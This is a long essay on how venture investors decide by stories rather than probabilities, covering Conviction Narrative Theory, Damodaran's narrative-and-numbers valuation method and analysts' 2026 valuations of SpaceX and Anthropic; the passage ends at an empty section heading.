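Investors who advise founders describe much the same behaviour as bhauth does, often with approval. The Altos investor thinks a good pitch is a good story, which the listener should feel as well as understand. This investor dismisses most market-size charts, calling those built up from customers and prices "often bogus" and those from research firms "always bogus". The investor considers the most important question to be why the time is right, and says founders almost always fail to answer it by describing how trends in technology, markets and users' behaviour have come together.

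According to NextView, an investor who believes in a large trend expects, perhaps without realizing it, that the trend will either enlarge the market or give the new company an unusually high share of it. For example, once investors believed that business software was moving onto the internet, they could imagine a new product for a single industry quickly reaching $100 million in revenue.

These beliefs change over time. At first, almost nobody thought Ring, which made doorbells with cameras, could become big enough. Investors later became more willing to believe in internet-connected household devices, then lost interest again. NextView thinks AI now helps many companies overcome the objection that their market is too small, "even if it's not entirely justified".

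The firm also describes a tactic called the future bet, in which the founder shifts the conversation from today's market to one simple claim about the future. Many founders use it to argue that AI will inevitably take over a certain kind of repetitive office work, and that a large software company will therefore emerge in that category. An investor who accepts this argument has set the probability of the trend close to 1. She has also assumed that the winner will be a new company, although existing suppliers might add AI to their products.

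### Betting on what later investors will believe

A commenter on *story-based decision-making* asked whether this was all a beauty contest, and bhauth agreed that this was a big factor. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible competitor ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Keynes argued that it likewise makes no sense to pay 25 for a share you think is worth 30 if you expect the market to price it at 20 in three months.

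Keynes was writing about shares that people can sell on any day. A venture investor usually can't sell for years, and her company will need more money from other investors long before it makes a profit. *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, a dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines that people widely believe the best founders have red hair. A seed investor who sees that this is nonsense still can't profit by backing blond founders, because the next round's investors will refuse to fund them and the companies will fail. Those investors may not believe it either, but may expect the investors after them to. With listed shares, someone prepared to wait ten years can often ignore the fashion and still do well if the company makes the profits she expected.

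Suppose the car-battery company needs two more rounds of funding. If its story is popular, it has an 80% chance of raising each round, and so a 64% chance of raising both. If the story is unpopular, the chances are 40% for each round and 16% for both. The same business is worth $18.4 million in the first case and $4.6 million in the second. So even an investor who doesn't care about the story should decline to pay $15 million when other investors dislike it.

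Some investors defend this reasoning. Newcomer's *Martin Casado Isn’t Backing Down* reports that Casado, a partner at the large venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted in 2025 that investing against the consensus is dangerous in the early stage because later funding is "more and more consensus aligned". In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, a model by the economists Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, investors who expect money to be scarce later choose less innovative companies, and very new technologies may need a period of market enthusiasm to get started.

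Naval's *Why (Private) Investors are Herd Animals* gives a further reason to follow others. Information about private companies is scattered among many people, and investors decide one after another. When several have already invested, the next can infer that they know something she doesn't. This inference is weaker if the earlier investors were also copying others.

The survey evidence is mixed. More than 90% of the investors thought unicorns were overvalued, and those who had invested in one were just as likely to think so. Buying something you consider overpriced makes sense if you expect others to pay even more, though the investors may have thought their own unicorns were exceptions. In the interviews, however, most said market cycles had only a modest effect on their decisions. Some looked for popular sectors because they believed their funds' backers paid them to do so, others avoided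 popular sectors, and a third group said they backed the best companies whether or not the sector was popular.

The beauty contest also explains only why investors care about popular stories. bhauth tells founders to study the films an investor likes and the posts she shares, which would be useless if she cared only about what the next investor will think. In that case, investors at the same time and stage would also tend to like the same pitches, whereas investors who follow their own stories could react to one pitch as differently as the believer in home power and her colleague did.

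### Commitment and attention

Another commenter thought that a fallback plan makes investors doubt a founder's commitment rather than competence, and cited commanders who burned their ships so that their soldiers could not retreat. Nobody offered evidence that investors think this way. Presenting no fallback plan is also a weak signal of commitment because, unlike burning ships, leaving a plan out of a presentation doesn't stop the founder from using it.

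Lack of time is a better-supported explanation. The average firm spends 118 hours investigating a company before a deal closes, considers roughly 100 companies for each investment, and makes about four investments a year. Giving every company the same attention would take about 47,200 hours a year, but the firm's five senior investors, working 55 hours a week, have only about 13,750 hours between them. The firm has to reject most companies by some quick test, and it can quickly check whether an idea fits a belief about the future. The test does the most harm when investors still rely on it after the first cut, when they have time to estimate the probabilities.

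Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests why technical arguments may not persuade investors. Venture investors often meet founders who are cleverer than they are but have bad companies. An investor who gives in to clever arguments will soon lose a lot of money, so investors learn to distrust all such arguments, including the sound ones.

### Founders who learn the story

A quick test works less well once the people taking it know what it is. If founders of bad companies study the investor and rewrite their pitches until they fit her story as often as good companies' pitches do, a fit no longer doubles the odds, and the chance that the company is worth buying stays at 2%.

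bhauth's advice to study investors' tastes would have exactly this effect, and one reader complained that it sounded like advice for becoming a better grifter. bhauth answered that the post was partly meant to show people a kind of irrational thinking that they might recognise in themselves. The reader also asked where the investors who decide on the facts were. bhauth thought that private equity firms and engineering companies such as the chemical maker BASF check technology more carefully, but that engineering companies are conservative and usually require a return of at least 15%. People who could profit from the venture firms' mistakes mostly lack the money or the connections.

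Founders seem to adapt the projects themselves, not just how they present them. *Startup Catering to Venture Capitalists* (Li, 2023) compared the text of 62,088 first patent applications, filed by US start-ups between 2007 and 2018, with earlier applications from venture-backed companies. Start-ups whose applications were closer by one standard deviation were 27% more likely, relative to the average, to receive venture money. Applications that were far from the inventors' own experience but close to what venture firms had funded were 19.3% less likely to win a patent, and Li found no evidence that other patents cited the granted ones more often.

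This measures closeness to investors' past projects, which is not the same as fit with a story, and Li explains it without assuming that anyone is irrational. In Li's model, each investor a founder approaches has some chance of being able to tell whether the project is good. If that chance is 10%, a founder who approaches five investors has a 41% chance of reaching at least one who can tell. If it is 40%, the founder has a 92% chance. A founder may therefore choose a slightly worse project in a field investors know, because they can recognise it if it works and the founder can abandon it sooner if it doesn't. Li also found more of this behaviour in technologies whose investors employ data scientists to screen companies. Those investors have become better at judging ideas like the ones they have already funded, and founders have responded by bringing them more such ideas.

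## The case that stories are a sound way to decide

The investor who believes in home power can back the car-battery company within ten minutes, without the three probabilities she would need to value it. Some psychologists think that those probabilities don't exist, and that a story is a reasonable substitute. David Tuckett of University College London and his colleagues developed this account, called Conviction Narrative Theory, partly from interviews with fund managers. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2023) sets it out most fully. These psychologists accept Knight's view that nobody can calculate the chances of large one-off changes, so they don't think a person who decides by a story has calculated badly.

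According to Johnson and colleagues, a person making a decision has to represent what she believes about the world, then combine those beliefs with what she wants. Expected value uses probabilities for the first step and multiplication for the second. They give the example of a burglar who thinks he has a 20% chance of being caught, and who rates being caught at −8 and getting away at +3. They ask where the 20% and the −8 came from. In their theory, people use a narrative for the first step and feelings for the second.

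### What counts as a narrative

In the theory, a narrative is a mental picture of a situation that can hold four kinds of information: what causes what, in what order things happen, what the situation resembles, and which parts of it are good or bad. It need not hold all four at once, but it must be able to, so a list of probabilities or a map is not a narrative. The believer in home power has all four kinds. She thinks friendly regulators will cause sales, home trading will follow the spread of electric cars, utilities resemble the old landline companies, and the start-up is on the right side.

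This definition covers a person's explanation of the present as well as their account of the future. A narrative in this sense is in one person's head. People pass on only fragments of it, such as a striking comparison or a simple claim about causes, and others build these into narratives of their own. "In a gold rush, sell shovels" is one such fragment.

According to Johnson and colleagues, people judge whether a narrative is true by rules of thumb, preferring explanations that are simple, cover many facts, and match a familiar case. These rules often work, but they can mislead. For example, many people assume that good economic events cause other good ones, so they expect low inflation and low unemployment to go together, when one is often low while the other is high.

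### One purchase, step by step

Tuckett and Nikolic (2017), in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, apply the theory to a purchase by a fund manager, Tristan Cooper. His screening software had picked out a construction company worth about €2 billion. Its shares had fallen after a subsidiary disclosed accounting irregularities that cost about €60 million.

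Cooper first had to explain what he saw. Either the trouble was over and the shares were cheap, or more losses were coming. He already had a rule of looking for bargains among companies whose shares had fallen because of a temporary blow to their reputation. He visited the chief financial officer, heard what he considered a decent explanation, and concluded that this company fitted the rule.

He then imagined that the company would fix its problems, other investors would lose their prejudice against it, and the share price would recover. In the theory, this step is called simulation, and its outcome depends on the explanation he had chosen. If he had decided that the accounts were still unreliable, the same process would have led him to imagine another scandal.

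Cooper then judged the investment by feeling. The likely gain attracted him and the possible loss worried him. He reassured himself that a single loss of €60 million, or 3% of the company's value, shouldn't matter much, and he bought the shares. In the theory, a person can act once the feelings that draw her towards an imagined future outweigh those that push her away.

Finally, Cooper had to stick with the decision. Six months later the company revealed a second irregularity, of about €50 million. He held on at first, because he trusted the finance chief and thought he was "smarter than everyone else". Then he saw people he knew selling, and with the shares down about 14%, he sold too. The shares later made up the whole loss and kept rising.

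Tuckett and Nikolic conclude that Cooper's original case was right but that he couldn't keep believing it under the strain. Cooper agreed, since another €50 million made little difference to his arithmetic. But the second irregularity was also evidence that the first might not have been a one-off. Suppose he had been 80% sure that it was a one-off, and a second irregularity was four times as likely if the company had a lasting problem (both figures are invented). His confidence should then have fallen from 80% to 50%. Selling could have been sensible, even though the shares recovered.

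In Tuckett and Nikolic's theory, good conviction differs from bad in the person's state of mind, whatever the outcome. A person in an integrated state acts on her story but can still bear to notice evidence against it, while a person in a divided state shuts that evidence out and feels no doubt. The believer in home power could check which state she is in by trying to describe how the utilities might win and to name the news that would change her mind. If she can do neither, her confidence is weak evidence about the company.

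### What fund managers said

Tuckett's main evidence comes from interviews with 52 experienced fund managers in 2007 and 2011, who described their decisions to buy and sell. Independent coders sorted 165 accounts of purchases from the 2007 interviews by theme. In 45%, the manager had spotted something attractive through unusual ability or effort. In 39%, the company or its sector offered an exceptional opportunity, in 27% there was a limit to how badly things could go, and in 26% the company had reliable managers.

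About 90% of the managers gave at least one account of why an investment was exciting, and 88% gave at least one in which they raised a worry and then answered it. Johnson and colleagues argue that managers need excitement to buy an investment and reassurance to keep from selling it too soon. Tuckett and Nikolic report that some managers had hired private investigators to settle their doubts. They also list 11 rules the managers used to find opportunities, including looking for complicated companies that the market had neglected and looking for companies with a lot of cash.

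The interviews show that professional investors talk about their decisions in stories, but Johnson and colleagues accept that this isn't conclusive evidence about how investors think. A manager who has to account for a purchase will probably tell a story about it, however he made the choice. Nick Chater, a psychologist at Warwick Business School, suggested in a commentary that people may make up such stories on the spot to justify what they do. He pointed out that readers miss large holes in plots. Raymond Chandler didn't know who had committed one of the murders in his novel *The Big Sleep*.

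Johnson and colleagues replied that a story can both guide a choice and justify it. A person who expects to have to justify a choice may choose differently, and experiments that change the causes or comparisons in a story also change the decisions that follow. Even if they are right, the interviews don't show that deciding by stories improves returns, because the coders counted themes and did not compare the returns of managers who relied on stories with those of managers who relied on estimates.

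*Selecting futures*, by Fenton‐O'Creevy and Tuckett, describes a case closer to venture investing, drawn from an earlier study of the American start-up Echelon. Echelon made chips that could control heating and air conditioning. Some of its managers planned to sell them through the large companies that already dominated the market, which risked making Echelon dependent on its future rivals. A sales employee suggested selling instead through the small contractors who customised the big companies' equipment. The chief executive visited three of them, and one owner reminded him of a person who had been crucial to his greatest business success, after which Echelon changed its strategy.

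This quick match between a new case and an old belief is what bhauth complained about, but Fenton‐O'Creevy and Tuckett present it as a reasonable way for a company with no usable probabilities to choose a direction. The visits were a cheap test of the idea, though the resemblance between two people was poor evidence about thousands of contractors. Fenton‐O'Creevy and Tuckett also warn that attachment to a single exciting story is dangerous, and give the dot-com bubble as an example.

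### What the experiments found

Johnson and Tuckett ran experiments to see whether people forecast share prices by extending a story. Participants read about invented companies, some with recent good or bad news. The news had a large effect on their forecasts, though under standard financial theory it should have had none, because it was already public when the latest share price was quoted.

| | Average forecast, next two weeks | Average forecast, next year |
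|---|---|---|
| After good news | +10.1% | +16.1% |
| After bad news | −5.9% | −5.9% |

Without news, participants expected a rise of 4.3% in two weeks. Real share prices tend to drift a little in the direction of recent news, but the drift later reverses, so the gap between the two forecasts should have narrowed over a year. Instead, it widened from 16 points to 22. Participants seem to have judged each company good or bad and expected it to stay that way. In another study, participants forecast stronger trends when they were given a reason for a price change, and they expected trends to continue even when told the change was random.

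Another experiment is more relevant to an investor considering several scenarios. Johnson and Hill gave participants information that made one government policy about 75% likely and another 25% likely, and asked them to forecast market prices. The forecasts changed a lot when the researchers changed the effect of the likelier policy, but did not change when they changed the effect of the less likely one. Participants had treated 75% as certain and 25% as impossible, which the researchers call digitization.

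An investor who does this with the car-battery company values it at about $1 million if she keeps the most likely market, or $148 million if she keeps the one in her story, instead of $18.4 million. Rounding off does little harm when the possible payoffs are similar, but most of a venture investor's expected return comes from outcomes she thinks are unlikely.

Imagining a future can also make it seem more likely. In a commentary, the Princeton psychologists Karalyn Enz and Diana Tamir described experiments in which people imagined one of two snacks or videos, picked at random by the researchers, and then chose between the two. People tended to choose the one they had imagined, even when they had liked both equally. Johnson and colleagues accept this as an addition to their theory. So a founder who gets an investor to picture a street of homes selling power may raise the investor's confidence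 without giving any evidence.

These results support the theory as a description of how people think, but most of them show people making mistakes. Johnson and colleagues argue that stories are a sound way to decide because of two kinds of learning. People revise their stories when their actions turn out badly, and groups keep and pass on the stories that lead to success. They admit that the second process is unreliable, because a story can spread by being catchy or by marking its tellers as members of a group.

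Venture investors learn slowly because many wait six to eight years for an exit. A story can look successful long before then if other investors believe it and keep funding companies that fit it. Text analysis suggests this can happen on a large scale. Nyman, Kapadia and Tuckett counted words expressing excitement and anxiety in Bank of England commentary, brokers' reports and news articles. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the stories in these texts became more alike, with more excitement and less anxiety.

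### Everything or nothing

*Conviction Narrative Theory* appeared with 27 sets of commentaries and a reply. In one commentary, critics asked whether it was a theory of everything or of nothing. If people use narratives only when they can't know the probabilities, the critics argued, the theory should explain how people recognise such situations. If people use narratives for every decision, the theory may be just a loose collection of ideas about causes, comparisons and emotions. They also objected that the theory doesn't explain where narratives come from.

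Johnson and colleagues replied that their contribution is to show how known mental processes fit together when people decide without probabilities, just as a car is a real invention even though other people invented the wheels and the brakes. They agreed that if people handled uncertainty differently from ordinary risk, they would need some way to recognise it. People mostly get their narratives from their families, colleagues and culture, and adapt them.

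They doubt that any general theory can predict which decision a person will make under radical uncertainty, or identify the right one. Conviction Narrative Theory can therefore explain how the believer in home power and her sceptical colleague each became sure, but it can't show which of their stories to invest in.

### Whether people keep one story or several

Johnson and colleagues think that people settle on one explanation and usually imagine one future for each choice. Breithaupt, Hicks and colleagues disagree in *High-stakes decisions do not require narrative conviction but narrative flexibility* (2023). They adapt an example from the theory, in which a widow hears a noise downstairs at night. It might be a burglar or her lover arriving unannounced. If she commits to the wrong explanation, she will either attack her lover or run to embrace a burglar. She does better to keep both in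 mind and choose an action that suits either.

Those who defend stories as a sound way to decide cite research on reading. To feel suspense, a reader has to imagine both a feared ending and a hoped-for one, and readers can still recall how events might have gone differently after they learn what happened.

In their reply, Johnson and colleagues said that people can consider several futures but only one at a time, and that they don't weight each by its probability. People adopt one provisionally and may still have doubts about it. In one of their experiments, participants ignored the less likely explanation when making a forecast, but were less confident in the forecast if that explanation pointed to a different result.

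Having doubts and weighting outcomes lead an investor to different decisions. If she has doubts, she may buy half the shares now and half after the first region opens its market, a plan that works fairly well in both futures. But she can't judge from her doubts alone whether $15 million is a fair price, because that depends on how much weight the less likely future should get.

### Whether a Bayesian model would do the same work

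Other commentators proposed that probabilities could do everything that narratives do. A hierarchical Bayesian model puts probabilities on other probabilities. Suppose the investor thinks the largest car-battery market has a 20% chance if regulators are willing and a 3% chance if they are reluctant. If she considers the two equally likely, the overall chance is 11.5%. If the device then sells strongly in the first region, and such sales are three times as likely if the largest market will emerge as if it won't, the chance of that market rises to 28%. The chance that regulators are willing also rises, from 50% to 57%, and she can use that when she judges other companies that depend on them.

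"Regulators are willing" works like a story here, because it links several predictions and changes with the evidence. Two of the commentators suggested treating narratives this way, as the structure of a person's higher-level priors.

Johnson and colleagues made three objections. They doubt that people have priors about such events, and think that any numbers people give when pressed are improvised and have little to do with how they act. They also argue that the economy can change in ways that make the model itself out of date. Finally, they note that a Bayesian would average over the possibilities, but people in the digitization experiments did not. This last objection is about how people reason, which doesn't settle how they should. The first is harder to answer, because the investor may have no better grounds for saying that willing and reluctant regulators are equally likely than she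 had for her original 10%.

The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Johnson and colleagues don't think that all futures are equally plausible. They say that people can judge one event more likely than another without estimating either probability, just as they can see which of two bags holds more black marbles without counting. The investor may need only a comparison like this, because she can buy if she is confident that the probability of the largest market is above its break-even level.

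In another commentary, Matthew Ford and John Kay, a co-author of *Radical Uncertainty*, argued that the theory need not conflict with Savage's theorem. Savage started from a person's preferences and didn't explain how they form, so stories could be part of the explanation.

### From a story to a valuation

Aswath Damodaran, who valued Uber at $5.9 billion in 2014, also thinks that investors need stories, but that they should turn each story into numbers. He set out the method in his 2017 book *Narrative and Numbers* and was still using it in 2026. An analyst writes a brief story about the business, tests it, converts it into the inputs of a valuation, calculates the value and then revises the story as news arrives. Damodaran wants the method to make people who like stories check them with numbers, and to make people who like spreadsheets explain what their figures assume about the business.

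For the car-battery company, one story could be that some regions will let households sell power, and that the start-up will supply a tenth of the devices sold there. The story has to be about this company, because even if homes become power stations, other companies could make the money.

The first test is whether the story is possible. A company can't sell more than its whole market or grow faster than the economy forever. Even the $30 billion market passes this test, since it requires selling 60 million devices a year at $500 each, and carmakers sell more vehicles than that. The second test is whether the story is plausible, meaning that someone could give good reasons to expect it. A story fails this test if the company grows quickly without investing, or earns high profits for years without attracting competitors. The third test is whether the story is probable, which requires evidence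 that it is likely to happen. For the largest market, that would mean signs that most regulators are ready to open their markets.

The analyst then turns the story into inputs. Market size and the company's share of it give revenue. The strength of competition affects the profit margin. The cost of factories, stock and staff determines reinvestment, the money the company must put back into the business to grow. Damodaran often estimates reinvestment from the revenue that each invested dollar adds.

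Reinvestment can change the decision. Suppose each dollar invested adds $2 of yearly revenue, revenue grows evenly over ten years, profits and losses before the sale cancel out, and companies that fail do so before spending much. The other assumptions stay the same, including the 5% chance of success and the 15% discount rate.

| Story | Market in ten years | Company's revenue | Reinvestment over ten years | Value today without reinvestment | Value today with reinvestment |
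|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities keep households out | $0.2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $1.0 million | $0.7 million |
| Some regions open | $2 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $9.9 million | $7.4 million |
| Nearly all regions open | $30 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $148 million | $111 million |

Paying for growth lowers every value by a quarter. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average falls from $18.4 million to $13.7 million, so the investor should no longer pay $15 million. To justify that price, the chance of the largest market would have to be at least 11%, up from 7.7%. The story of a world full of small power stations leaves out the $1.5 billion that the company would have to raise, probably by selling new shares, which would shrink her stake.

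Damodaran distinguishes news by how much it changes a story. If courts ban households from selling power, the story is over. If a competitor cuts its prices, the story still holds, but with a lower margin. If the device turns out to suit office buildings, the story expands to include a new market. His 2015 revaluation of Uber combined the last two kinds of change.

### Where the probability goes missing

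Damodaran states the chance that a business fails as a number, such as the 10% he used for Zomato, but in his tests he expresses probabilities in words. A market that is only possible can add value just as an option, a right to expand later that may turn out to be worth nothing. A plausible market can raise the growth forecast, and a probable one belongs in the expected cash flows.

The method doesn't require investors to estimate how probable the whole story is. An investor who thinks the middle story is the most probable values the company at $7.4 million. One who believes in home power and thinks the largest market is probable values it at $111 million. Both may have applied every test honestly and done the arithmetic correctly. Damodaran and Gurley disagreed in this way about Uber.

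Damodaran sometimes deals with uncertainty by having a computer draw a valuation's inputs thousands of times from ranges, which gives a spread of values instead of one. If the ranges all come from the middle story, with a market of, say, $1 billion to $4 billion, the draws will never include the $30 billion market.

An investor can fill the gap by valuing the company under each story and weighting the results by probability, as in the $13.7 million average. Each story describes a possible future, its market size, and links between price, competition and growth that a list of scenarios may miss. She still has to estimate the probabilities herself.

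## What SpaceX and Anthropic were said to be worth in 2026

SpaceX and Anthropic both listed their shares in 2026, and several analysts published the market sizes, profit margins and, for SpaceX, the probabilities behind their valuations. Both companies already had billions of dollars in yearly revenue, so the analysts had much more information than the investor has about the car-battery company. They still disagreed by hundreds of billions of dollars about SpaceX and by a factor of ten about Anthropic.

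### A $28.5 trillion market

In the prospectus it made public on 20 May, SpaceX said it had identified "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history". It put that market at $28.5 trillion a year, excluding China and Russia (Fortune, 2026). Space services made up $370 billion of the total, and satellite internet and phone services $1.6 trillion. The other $26.5 trillion came from AI, a business it had entered by buying xAI, and $22.7 trillion of that was for AI applications sold to companies.

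Companies choose their own market-size figures. The US securities regulator can object to exaggerated ones, but Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, thought this very unlikely in SpaceX's case, according to Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026). Past figures have been poor guides, some too high and others too low. WeWork claimed a $1.6 trillion market for a stock offering that it later withdrew. In 1997, Amazon told investors only about worldwide book sales, then $90 billion a year.

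Damodaran thought SpaceX's totals were far too high. After reading the prospectus, he estimated the market for AI products and services at $3–4 trillion in his slides *Separating the wheat from the chaff in financial statements!* He assumed SpaceX would take $160 billion of it and valued the whole company at $1.25–1.3 trillion.

Reading the prospectus had greatly changed his forecast but barely changed his valuation. He had previously expected $80 billion of AI revenue and an operating margin of 45%, for an operating profit of $36 billion. Signs that xAI wanted to sell to large companies led him to double his revenue forecast to $160 billion. But he also expected competition and the high cost of running AI to hold down profits, so he cut the margin to 25%, for an operating profit of $40 billion. SpaceX would also have to invest more to reach the higher revenue.

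### Three scenarios for SpaceX

Morningstar valued SpaceX by averaging scenarios, as the investor did with the car-battery company. In *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built three scenarios around whether SpaceX can make money from data centres in orbit. That requires Starship, the giant rocket SpaceX is still developing, to fly often and cheaply. They expect no answer before 2028.

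| Scenario | Probability | Orbital data centres | AI revenue in 2035 | Value of the AI business today | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Go | 43% | Fail, and SpaceX gives up around 2028 | $8 billion | −$82 billion | $41 |
| MVP (minimum viable product) | 50% | Win about 4% of AI computing | $75 billion | $284 billion | $70 |
| Moonshot | 7% | Win 20% of AI computing by 2040 | $253 billion | $1,370 billion | $154 |
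| Weighted average | | | $59 billion | $203 billion | $63 |

At $63 a share, SpaceX would be worth about $830 billion. Quartz (2026) reported $780 billion, a figure from an earlier Morningstar report, *When Unicorns Fly*. SpaceX offered its shares in June at $135, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

The rocket and satellite businesses account for about $40 of the $63. A more pessimistic forecast for satellite internet lowers the value by only $5, while the choice of AI scenario changes it by $113. Morningstar's *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued* explains that the 7% for the Moonshot is the chance of both Starship becoming reusable and the data centres succeeding on a large scale. The investor reached her 10% for the largest car-battery market in the same way.

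Owens and colleagues also calculated the probabilities that would make a price of $135 fair. If failure is ruled out, the Moonshot needs a 77% probability and the MVP 23%. If failure remains possible and the ratio of its probability to the MVP's is unchanged, the Moonshot needs a probability of about 80%.

Changing a probability by a few percentage points could reverse the decision on the car-battery company, but it hardly matters for SpaceX. An investor who thinks the Moonshot is three times as likely as Morningstar does would value the shares at $77, and one who gives it an even chance would value them at $105. Neither should buy at $135.

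That conclusion depends on the list being complete and its values being about right. Morningstar gave no value to SpaceX's more distant plans, such as making chips on the Moon and building a city on Mars, and described the extra $72 a share as the price of taking part in them.

By late June the shares were trading at $157, according to SentiSense's *A Billion Dollar Gap*. That is more than Morningstar thought they would be worth if its Moonshot scenario were certain, so no set of probabilities for its three scenarios can justify the price. Buyers must have expected larger profits within those scenarios, had another scenario in mind, or planned to resell at a higher price.

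Before the offering, Damodaran wrote that SpaceX might well go public at a valuation of $1.8 trillion and see its share price jump, in which case traders who bought at the start would profit. He wouldn't buy at that price himself because he invested based on his own estimate of the company's value. But he wouldn't bet against the shares either, since market mood could push the price higher.

### Why Damodaran and Morningstar differ

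Damodaran and Morningstar both had the prospectus and thought the offer price too high, but their valuations differ by about $445 billion. Most of that gap comes from AI, and their published figures can be used to roughly divide it between market size, market share and margin.

Morningstar's market size can be inferred by dividing revenue by market share. In its MVP scenario, orbital data centres earn $47 billion from 4% of AI computing, which implies a market of about $1.2 trillion. In its Moonshot scenario, they earn $225 billion from 20%, which implies about $1.1 trillion. The table uses the midpoint of these two figures, and $3.5 trillion as the middle of Damodaran's range. It places his $160 billion in about 2035, on the assumption that this forecast runs ten years, as his usually do.

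| | Morningstar's average | Damodaran | Damodaran's figure as a multiple of Morningstar's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI market | $1.15 trillion | $3.5 trillion | 3.0 |
| SpaceX's share | 5.1% | 4.6% | 0.9 |
| AI revenue | $59 billion | $160 billion | 2.7 |
| Operating margin | 28% | 25% | 0.9 |
| AI operating profit | $16.5 billion | $40 billion | 2.4 |

On these figures, the difference in profit comes entirely from market size, and differences in market share and margin slightly narrow it. Damodaran counted everything that customers would spend on AI products and services, while Morningstar's forecast is based mainly on sales of computing power, a smaller market.

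How much of the difference comes from market size and how much from share is less certain than it looks in the table, because Morningstar's 20% share is for 2040 and its revenue figures are for 2035. If SpaceX had only half of those market shares by 2035, the implied market would be $2.3 trillion, and share would explain slightly more of the difference than market size.

In Morningstar's scenarios, an AI business with $19 billion of profit in 2035 is worth $284 billion today, and one with $100 billion is worth $1,370 billion. By linear interpolation between those scenarios, Damodaran's $40 billion of profit would be worth about $570 billion, $360 billion more than Morningstar's average. So AI accounts for about four-fifths of the $445 billion difference. The rest comes from the rocket and satellite businesses and from other inputs.

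### Anthropic's prospectus

Fortune (2026) reported in August, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that Anthropic wanted to present investors with a market of about $30 trillion, a quarter of the world's yearly output. The same month, Damodaran called a $22 trillion AI market "fiction" in his slides *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) expected both optimists and pessimists to use the filing to justify what they already believed, and he listed evidence for each side. Revenue in the first half of the year was about 14 times that of a year earlier, but growth slowed in the third quarter. Computing costs had fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%, but Anthropic had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing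 in later years. Customers paying more than $1 million a year had risen from under 100 to 1,900, but the five largest customers still supplied a quarter of revenue.

His own valuation was $1.48 trillion. The Chinese news report *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (金融界, 2026) gives his main assumptions. He expected revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, with a best case of $1.5 trillion and a worst case of $200 billion. He used an operating margin of 27.5% and a discount rate of 9.74%, and assumed that each dollar invested would add $3 of yearly revenue.

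Damodaran valued the path he considered most likely, and that value can differ from the average. If value rises in proportion to revenue, his worst case is worth about $300 billion and his best about $2.2 trillion. An investor who gives the middle case a 50% probability and the other two 25% each gets average revenue of $925 billion and a value of $1.37 trillion. The average is lower than the most likely value because the worst case is further from the middle than the best case is. For the car-battery company, the average was higher than the most likely value because almost all of the value came from an unlikely success.

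### A valuation ten times lower

Dina (2026) reported in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* that the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion. The firm published its report on 6 October, almost three weeks before the prospectus, so it had less information than Damodaran.

Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $2 trillion at the time, and the firm also calculated what that price would require, as Damodaran had done in August. The table shows both calculations and both valuations. The revenue in New Constructs' low and middle cases follows from the growth rates and profits that Dina gives.

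| | Yearly revenue in about ten years | Operating margin after tax | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Constructs, low case | $445 billion | 20% | $144 billion |
| New Constructs, middle case | $1.2 trillion | not given | $1.1 trillion |
| Damodaran, October | $1 trillion | about 21% | $1.48 trillion |
| New Constructs, to justify $2 trillion | $3.6 trillion | 10% | $2 trillion |
| Damodaran, to justify $2 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 30% | $2 trillion |

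In the last two rows, New Constructs and Damodaran agreed almost exactly on the profit that a $2 trillion company would have to earn, about $360 billion. They differed only on how much Anthropic would have to sell to earn it, because they assumed different profit margins. The required revenue is $3.6 trillion at a 10% margin and $1.2 trillion at 30%.

The gap between the two valuations is harder to explain. If the tax rate is 25%, Damodaran's after-tax margin is about 21%, almost the same as New Constructs'. His revenue is 2.25 times that of New Constructs' low case. After accounting for revenue, the valuations still differ by a factor of about 4.5, which is unrelated to Anthropic's market, share or margin in the 2030s.

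The difference in value must come from the steps between a future profit and a price today. At 15 times profit, the $89 billion that Anthropic earns in New Constructs' low case would make it worth $1.3 trillion in 2035, or about $580 billion today at Damodaran's discount rate. A value of $144 billion therefore implies very large costs before 2035 or very little growth after it. The middle case also suggests this, because its revenue is higher than Damodaran's but its value is lower.

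The return on an investment in Anthropic also depends heavily on its revenue in the near future. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated what a buyer at a $2 trillion valuation would earn if revenue, after next year, grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years. If next year's revenue is $82 billion, which assumes the third quarter's slowdown continues, the buyer would earn 2.2–4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds. If it is $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4–13.9% a year. Anthropic has published only a few quarters of results, and they are consistent with both revenue figures.

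### The listing

Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share in November, then sold the shares at $83, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

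Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value than the $1.5 trillion of the night before, even though the share price had risen. The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted value, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later, while the $1.3 trillion appears to leave those shares out. With those shares included, the company ended the day at about $1.75 trillion.

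Damodaran's valuation of $1.48 trillion almost exactly matched the offer price, but this is weak evidence that his forecast for 2036 is right. The price rose by a third and lost 13% within a day, while investors learned next to nothing about the AI market of the 2030s.

### Whether anyone can put probabilities on this

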